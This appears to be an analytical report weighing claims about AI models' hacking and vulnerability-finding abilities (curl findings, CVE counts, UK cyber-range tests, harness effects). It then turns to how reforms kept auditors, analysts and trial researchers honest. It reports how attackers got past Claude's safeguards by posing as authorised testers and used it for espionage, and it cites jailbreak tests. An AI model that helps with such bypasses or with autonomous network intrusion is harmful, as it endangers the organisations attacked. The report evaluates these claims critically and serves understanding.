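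The May scan found few flaws in curl, but by mid-June eighteen vulnerabilities were waiting for announcement, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced another 22 for the October release, including one "rather significant flaw" that made the team bring the release forward. Some of these may have been in new code, but Mythos probably missed others. The low count in May could therefore reflect the limits of the scan as much as the quality of curl.

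A later batch of findings held up less well. In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up and leaves them to check the results. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a colleague enrolled curl at the end of October and that the first automated message arrived on 5 November. Poireault reports that curl received 45 findings. Of the 34 that curl had published, VulnCheck reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine were awaiting a decision. Curl had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 findings it had decided on.

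VulnCheck presents this as a reason to doubt the 94.2% true-positive rate. The comparison is not quite fair, because that rate covers findings that outside firms reviewed, and these went to curl without review. curl is also an unusually hard target, and some of the 19 may be real bugs that do not threaten security. But the result suggests that people should not apply the 94.2% rate to unreviewed findings, which are now most of what maintainers receive. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by November, 3,225 had no outside review.

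Rejecting a report also takes time. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since 26 October the curl project has wanted people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public issues instead of confidentially. Cornelißen links the change to what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Public reporting makes the work easier to share, but attackers can now read about minor flaws as soon as the developers do.

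### What OpenAI and Google count

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a set of figures for its product Codex Security. In June, OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and that over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed". It did not give a true-positive rate, a breakdown by severity, or the number of findings users had dismissed.

The larger figure is hard to interpret because an automatic check might record a fix when a scanner raises a false alarm and does not repeat it after someone edits the code. OpenAI's announcement does not rule this out. The 70,000 figure is more reliable because users marked those findings as fixed themselves, though they did not necessarily confirm that each one was a vulnerability. Both figures are better measures of how much customers use the product than of how many flaws attackers can no longer exploit.

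In OpenAI's open-source initiative, Patch the Planet, security experts validate the model's findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before they reach the maintainers. Its first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of accepted patches. In June, Stenberg described what seems to be part of this work. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, which was working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability at the time. Mythos had also produced one a month earlier, so the curl results give no reason to think that Anthropic's claims are unusually inflated.

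Outsiders can follow an individual flaw more easily in Google's public list than in Anthropic's ledger, because Google names the product from the start. But Google's list includes a flaw only once Google has reported it, so it doesn't show how many candidates Google's staff rejected beforehand. Anthropic does show that earlier stage, which is partly why it is easier to criticise.

### Why CVE totals are a weak measure

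A CVE number shows only that someone described a flaw and obtained an identifier for it. Although an international programme issues these numbers, counting them is not necessarily a neutral way to compare developers. In August 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company JFrog had examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The US government's official vulnerability database had listed the invented flaws, including supposedly critical ones in SQLite, a widely used database program, and one with the maximum severity score of 10.

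There is no sign that an AI developer was behind this. Still, the 54 fake flaws outnumber the 40 CVEs that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic's researchers in April. If the fakes had come out a few months earlier, anyone ranking finders by CVE count that spring would have placed their inventor ahead of Anthropic.

CVE totals can also be too low. Companies do not normally request a CVE for a flaw in their private systems, so most of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs probably have none. Open-source maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. CVEs also do not always match findings one to one. On Anthropic's dashboard, a single memory error in FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely, appears under two CVE numbers.

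The counts are more useful when they come from organisations that check their own software. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI counted only CVEs from 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, to exclude unreliable submissions. The number of high and critical CVEs from these organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This is good evidence that serious flaws were being disclosed much faster around the time of the Mythos launch. It is weaker evidence that Mythos was responsible, because defenders were also spending far more on finding flaws, with help from Project Glasswing's credits. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

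VulnCheck also uses CVEs to check whether attackers are interested in the flaws that Anthropic finds. In late September it knew of attacks on two of about 300, according to The Hacker News, and by November on two of 442. One flaw was in Ghost, a program for running websites, and the other was in Rejetto HFS, a file server. VulnCheck thinks this undermines what Anthropic said about the danger at the launch.

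The figure fits that view, but it also fits a programme that is working. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of all published flaws, and Anthropic tries to have each flaw it finds fixed before the details come out. If maintainers patched every flaw in time and users installed every patch, there would be no attacks, however dangerous the flaws had been. VulnCheck could test its argument better by comparing the flaws Anthropic found with others of similar severity in similar software. Even that comparison would be weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with their own AI models, since Anthropic's count does not include them.

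## Are the claims about model capability and real attacks sound?

Developers make three claims about hacking that are easy to confuse: that a model can carry out attacks, that no other model can do the same, and that real attackers already use AI this way. The UK government's testers have confirmed the first claim on simulated networks. The second was true of Mythos Preview only briefly, and only for some skills. Attackers do use AI, but the most dramatic account depends almost entirely on one developer's own records.

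### Tests on simulated networks

The best outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release. It has no security product to sell, but it relies on developers to provide models early and without safeguards, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short puzzles that each require one hacking skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model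 to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did almost as well, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Neither gap means much, because three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview's expert score at 73%.

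The table adds later results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
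| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions and that Glasswing's partners received the stronger one. AISI's first figures therefore understated the capability of what Anthropic was offering. By May, the models were close to the limit of what AISI's puzzles could measure. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

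AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a weak route for models to find. A typical successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The run of just over five hours that made the headlines was the fastest of twelve.

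These results also support OpenAI's rating of its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity, which it gave in a document published on 17 November. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), one criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI watched the model do this and agreed with the rating, so in this case, at least, the developer did not exaggerate how dangerous its model was.

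### What the simulations leave out

In The Last Ones, the attacker starts inside the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Zero Energy has automatic defences but no security team, and it is smaller than most corporate networks. AISI also made a mistake in setting it up, giving the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9 reports that the models had no passwords but in effect started with a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a well-protected network, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or avoid detection.

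AISI also turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and AISI's results can't be used to check it. A company worried about criminals with ordinary accounts would need to know both how capable the model is and how well the safeguards work.

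Other testers have tried models on real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the company's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, each at least roughly double the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. Irregular is a security company whose tests appear in safety or launch documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It needs developers' cooperation, but it has no obvious reason to favour one of them.

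Developers' own benchmark scores are harder to interpret and can err in either direction. Epoch AI suspects that frontier models have almost reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, partly because the instructions do not make clear that a model must reproduce one particular flaw. Small differences near the top of that test are therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability. ExploitGym's makers told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of its flaws can be turned into the full exploit the test requires. If OpenAI used the standard settings in June, GPT-5.5-Cyber's score of 39.5% was about three-fifths of the achievable maximum, so the published figure understated the model's ability. Epoch AI sells no security tools, though OpenAI has paid it to build a mathematics benchmark.

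Automatic grading can exaggerate danger too. Riegler and colleagues tried 225 jailbreaks on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge scored 40% of them as successes. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had flagged and found nothing that would help anyone do harm. The judge had often counted detailed refusals as cooperation. Only one person read the responses, but three other automatic graders, using a stricter standard, also put the harmful share far lower, between about 2% and 12%.

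### How far ahead Mythos was

Anthropic's leaked draft described Mythos as far ahead of every other model. To test this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was an estimated seven months ahead of the trend (range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI found no good public test of how well models find new ones, and thinks it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them.

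AISI's May results also favour Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5 and was the only model to finish Cooling Tower, which simulates a network with industrial equipment. But each model had only ten attempts at each range. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear about one time in fifteen.

Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and that anyone could use it. This was a fair reading of AISI's first results, though the newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better than GPT-5.5. Schneier does not sell a rival scanner. Anthropic gave Mythos's unusual power as its reason for restricting the model, but the restriction achieves less if a similar model is on general sale.

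OpenAI appears to have overtaken Anthropic within a few months, at least on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks. Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5 in June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% and its later GPT-6 Astra scored 59%. Irregular had told Epoch AI in June that scores from different developers were comparable. AISI has not yet run Zero Energy on models from developers other than Anthropic, so it cannot say who leads now.

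Models that anyone can download are also catching up. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on puzzles and Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on ranges. That puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. A long run on a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model. AISI cautions that these results do not predict how soon an open model will match the larger jump that Mythos Preview made.

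A developer's claim that only one model can do something may be true when made but outdated by the time a customer's annual contract is up for renewal.

### Small models and the showcase flaws

Some critics went further and argued that small, cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had shown. Their main evidence was an experiment by the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes isolating the relevant code for flaws in Anthropic's announcement and giving it to eight smaller models. All eight spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one model explained it fully, and another labeled the code secure.

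These models were given the single flawed function and some background, including the fact that a key value came from the network. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this and adds that the models also got a description of the flaw. Fort says the first request gave them a strong hint but not a description. Mythos had some guidance too, since Anthropic's set-up ranked files by how exposed they were to attackers, but it still had to find the right function among a great many harmless ones.

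A reader of Fort's post raised a better objection. The reader gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each, and added the results to his post. The models found the real flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious flaw. A scanner with those rates would raise about 6,670 alarms, and only ten would be real. Most functions would probably cause fewer false alarms than one that recently had a flaw, but a maintainer could not work with a false-alarm rate close to this.

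Fort acknowledges this and does not claim that small models can find and exploit such flaws from start to finish. But the news media can exaggerate sceptical findings as easily as alarming ones. The Decoder covered AISLE's experiment and a similar study under the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which went far beyond what Fort's results could support.

Fort's main conclusion is that success depends more on the system around a model than on the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, just as Anthropic has an interest in crediting its model. AISLE's record is its better evidence. Fort reports more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws announced in one OpenSSL release, and maintainers outside the company accepted them. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE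 with six of 18 recent flaws in curl, where Mythos Preview had found just one. AISLE did the work Fort describes with models from several developers, including Anthropic, and did much of it before Mythos Preview was available. So a skilled team did not need Mythos to find serious flaws in important software.

AISLE has also published a comparison of its record with Anthropic's, based on public advisories and credits. AISLE admits that the comparison leaves out findings that either company has not yet made public. Anthropic had thousands of those, so the comparison probably favors AISLE.

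### How much the harness contributes

The software around a model, called a harness, gives the model tools, splits up the work and checks the results. A good harness can make a weak model look more capable than it is.

Riegler and colleagues, who work at Norwegian research institutes and universities, showed this with a very small model and a test program with nine planted flaws. With a harness that included several hand-built components, the system found all nine. Without those components, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and it pointed to the right line of code in only two cases. Reporting "nine out of nine" as the model's score would credit the model with work that people did when they built the components.

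The model in that experiment was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how much Mythos or GPT-6 Astra depends on a harness. In a study closer to the frontier, which Riegler and colleagues cite, scores on one benchmark ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness, with the model held fixed. The same researchers used software to improve a harness automatically and, with an open-weight model, found ten previously unknown flaws in a major web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten.

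But a harness cannot explain all of the results. The two Astra models broke into the simulated network in all 23 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to anything except the models.

Customers need to know whether to pay for the model or the harness. A developer that charges by the token has a reason to credit the model, while a company like AISLE, which can switch between models, has a reason to credit the harness. A fair report would describe the harness and include results from running an older or cheaper model in it. Few announcements do this, though Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on building exploits came close.

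### Three models on the same code

In November 2026 the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in the same harness on three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false alarms and behaviour the projects had documented. Only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's.

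Echo concludes that an attacker using one model may see flaws that a defender using another will miss. The warning is sensible, but the low overlap does not prove that the models differ in which flaws they can find. The three models made 143 discoveries between them, or about 48 each. If the projects contained 300 issues, all equally easy to find, and each model found 48 of them at random, any two models would share about eight and all three would share about one, which is almost exactly what Echo found. Two runs of the same model might differ just as much. Repeating the test several times with each model would show whether the choice of model matters or whether more searching is enough.

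Either explanation counts against the idea that only one model can find a certain class of flaws. Mythos 5.1 produced the most confirmed findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found real issues that the other two missed. The search cost $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 was the worst at judging which flaws an attacker could use, so users would spend some of the savings checking its findings.

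The study also suggests that models other than Claude overrate severity. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and Echo's automatic tests confirmed 31 of those, or 56%. The equivalent figure for Mythos Preview's open-source findings in May was 62%. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not classify it as a vulnerability. Testing showed that its severity was low.

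Echo sells software components with known flaws already fixed. Its chief technology officer used the study to argue that flaws are now easy to find but hard to fix, which favors the company's product. The sample of three projects is also small, and outsiders cannot repeat the work yet because Echo is withholding the projects' names until their maintainers have fixed the flaws.

### Whether the warning was justified

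If other models can do much of what Mythos does, the danger Anthropic warned about in April is greater, because more people could carry out such attacks. Schneier's comparison with GPT-5.5 therefore supports Anthropic's claim that defenders should hurry, though it weakens the company's claim to be special. Alex Stamos called Glasswing necessary because he expected open models to catch up within months.

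A more serious argument against the warning is that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI considers this argument but concludes that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'", and that releasing them widely would force everyone to patch much faster. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and criminals may take a while to adopt new tools. Still, its release suggests that a capable model can be on sale for months without the worst outcome, which is a reason to distrust predictions of immediate disaster.

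Government experts have become more worried since then. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC has no product to sell, but as a national security agency, it is more likely to be blamed for a missing warning than for an unnecessary one. Its advice was based on tests of OpenAI's models, so it supports the general warning about AI attacks but not any claim about Mythos in particular.

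### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 report described espionage that attackers had already carried out with Claude Code, whereas the claims so far concern what models can do. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had attacked about thirty organisations and broken into a few. According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm carrying out authorised tests.

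Security firms that expose a campaign like this usually publish technical traces, such as internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can search their own systems for the same attackers. Anthropic published none. It also did not name the victims, explain in detail why it blamed China, or show how it reached its figure of 80% to 90%. Security researchers complained that they had no evidence to check and little they could act on. Anthropic said the attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, so there may have been little unusual software to describe. But the attackers must have used accounts and internet addresses, and Anthropic could have listed some of them or explained why it would not.

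The announcement also made the attack sound much faster than it was. It first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later Anthropic openly corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The error was most likely a careless mistake, but no outsider could have spotted it.

Other parts of the report do not read like a sales pitch. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret, and that this was still an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. It also admitted that its product had helped spies. But it argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it essential for defence, and a few months later it previewed a defensive product.

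AISI's measurements make Anthropic's account believable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign. AISI estimated that, with a fairly low limit on how much text it could process, the model would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A model like that could not reliably run a long attack by itself, but it could do most of the work if the attackers' own software divided the attack into small tasks, as Anthropic described. It would also fail often, which fits the small number of successful break-ins. However, the claim that "AI did 80% to 90% of the work" leaves out how much people contributed by building the software.

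Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* defended such reports, arguing that only the developers can see how attackers use their models. It warned that security teams that dismiss the reports as hype may be caught unprepared. It also pointed out that established security companies rarely disclose attacks on their own products until forced to. OpenAI publishes a similar series on misuse of its models.

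"It is marketing, and we can't forget that", Forrester wrote of the reports, because they show customers that the developer noticed the attack, stopped it and improved its safeguards. Such marketing could distort the overall picture even if every report were accurate. Developers can only report the misuse they catch, and they look best when they catch it early, so readers can't tell from the reports how common AI-driven attacks are or how many succeed unnoticed.

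Anthropic and OpenAI both now sell security products, so it is reasonable to expect the same technical detail from them as from their competitors. Forrester argued earlier that critics should not hold the two companies to the standards of the best security vendors because they were not security vendors, which is no longer true. Forrester also has a small stake, since it sells advice to the companies that read these reports and suggests using the reports as "ammo" to win bigger security budgets.

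There is evidence from outside the developers that attackers use AI. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team reported malicious software that used an open-weight model to write its commands, and linked it to a Russian state group. This supports the modest claim that attackers are adding AI to familiar methods, which is also how Forrester summarises the developers' reports. The only public evidence for the claim that AI has run almost an entire espionage campaign is Anthropic's own account, although Anthropic says it informed the victims and the authorities, who could confirm or correct it.

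## What has kept assessors honest in other trades?

Accountants, pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies also report on things that outsiders cannot easily check, and the people who pay them often have a stake in the answer. Other experts, such as mechanics and surgeons, sell the fix for the problems they diagnose. Researchers have tested several ways of keeping such assessors honest, sometimes in randomised experiments and sometimes only by comparing the years before and after a reform.

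### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year to measure emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) on average, but a full set of measurements at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

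The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for the new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

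Under the old system, many of the auditors' reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for fine particles, but when engineers checked, 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the engineers did. Under the new system, this gap shrank to about 5 points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

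Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure based on how much readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the behavior of the regulator, which seldom took severe action over small violations but threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extreme readings in the comparison group also enlarge the estimated reduction, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

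Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the experiment had no randomised comparison for the bonus. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and engineers might have learned to collude given more time.

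The researchers expect re-checks to do little if plants can still reward a lenient auditor with more work. Gujarat used to make plants change auditors after three years, for example, but a plant could choose another lenient one.

### Liability, verification, reputation and competition

In theory, the seller of a credence good provides the right service if customers can either verify what they received or hold the seller liable when it fails, although liability alone does not prevent overcharging. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this in a 2011 experiment with 936 students.

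Each buyer had a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A cheap repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A working repair was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers set their prices, and buyers decided whether to trade. Groups of eight played 16 rounds.

The researchers tried every combination of four protections. Under liability, the seller had to provide a repair that worked. Under verifiability, the seller could not bill for an expensive repair after doing a cheap one. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and under competition, they could choose among four sellers. The table shows some of the results, where gains are the share of the possible benefit from trading that buyers and sellers together achieved.

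| Protection | Buyers who traded | Gains achieved | Serious problems given a cheap repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |

Buyers and sellers achieved 84% of the possible gains under liability, and at most 27% under any other protection in the table. Reputation and competition together attracted slightly more buyers than liability did, but sellers gave most buyers with serious problems a cheap repair. Verifiability failed because of the prices sellers chose. In theory, sellers would choose prices that earn them the same profit on both repairs, such as 6 and 10, but only about 4% of the prices under verifiability met this condition. The most common pair was 6 and 8, which gave the seller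 a profit of 4 on a cheap repair and 2 on an expensive one, so sellers earned more by always doing the cheap repair. Competition lowered prices by about two points and attracted more buyers, but sellers did not treat them better.

As the theory predicts, liability did not stop overcharging. Sellers who could still misstate the bill charged the higher price for three-quarters of the cheap repairs.

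The experiment probably makes liability look better than it would be in practice. The software made an inadequate repair impossible, whereas a real customer has to prove in court that the expert was at fault. Buyers also learned after each round whether their repair had worked, but a company buying protection against hackers often can't tell whether it works. The participants were students who earned about 14 euros each, and professionals with a career to protect might care more about their reputation. In the version where buyers had no protection, 27% of sellers always provided the right repair, about as many as always provided the cheap one.

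### Registering a trial before the results are known

A medical researcher who measures twenty outcomes can usually find one that makes a drug look good. Advance registration is meant to prevent this by making researchers name their main outcome in a public database before they report results.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

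The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been close to the earlier 57%.

But ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin reject some other explanations, such as tougher comparisons, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They say they cannot show that registration caused the fall.

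The outcomes that the trials measured also changed. Roughly 16 of the 30 earlier trials used measures such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing deaths, but this does not explain the whole fall. Among trials whose main outcome was an event such as death, a heart attack or a stroke, the number showing a benefit still fell from about seven of 14 to one of 21.

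A more serious problem is that 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry. Researchers must have registered those trials after they began, so registration could not have stopped them from changing their minds before then.

*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, so 8% is low even for large trials. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* examined 35 fertility trials in leading journals. The share without a significant benefit rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, long after major journals began to require registration. Trials also grew much larger over the same period. The 2010–2015 group had only five trials, but the trend suggests that positive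 results can become rarer for reasons other than registration.

### Keeping analysts away from bankers

Investment banks employ analysts to advise the public on shares, and also earn fees from the companies whose shares the analysts rate. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral thesis on conflicts of interest, reports that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about six to one in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade the ratio was 50 to one. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares.

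A 2003 settlement between US regulators and the largest banks separated research from banking. It eventually covered twelve firms (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The banks could no longer tie analysts' pay to banking revenue, and a chaperone had to be present whenever analysts and bankers communicated.

The settlement reduced the most obvious bias. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, and that analysts whose bank had ties to a company were no longer more likely to recommend its shares. But those analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. The paper also found that recommendations as a whole became less informative, possibly in part because many banks replaced their five grades with three.

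After the settlement, analysts began to use the "top pick" label widely as another way to draw finer distinctions between shares. In *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?*, Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2024) found that a portfolio of top picks beat its expected return by 17.6% a year, so the label was useful to investors. But they warn that conflicts of interest could also affect which shares get the label.

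The settlement also had drawbacks. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016), a doctoral thesis, concludes that the pay rule caused many of the top-ranked analysts to leave the banks. In *Time to Move On*, Cook says that analysts also cover fewer companies than they used to, especially small ones. Cook gives several causes for this, so the settlement is at most partly to blame.

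In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a court approved. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the chaperones. Cook, who heads FINRA, the body that polices US brokers, replied that FINRA's rules still keep bankers from supervising analysts or setting their pay, and that these rules apply to more than 250 other firms. He added that analysts at several of the settlement's banks had broken the rules in 2014 while competing for a share offering. Cook was defending rules that FINRA wrote, but the 2014 case shows that the chaperones were not enough.

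### Auditors and credit ratings

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose accounts that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also created an independent overseer that decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors.

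*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, lists the separation of auditing from consulting among the main policies against conflicts of interest. It is hard to tell how well the separation worked, because the limits on consulting and the new overseer were introduced together and applied to the whole industry. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation, although three former SEC chairmen had supported it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

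Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this conflict affects ratings. One examined a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

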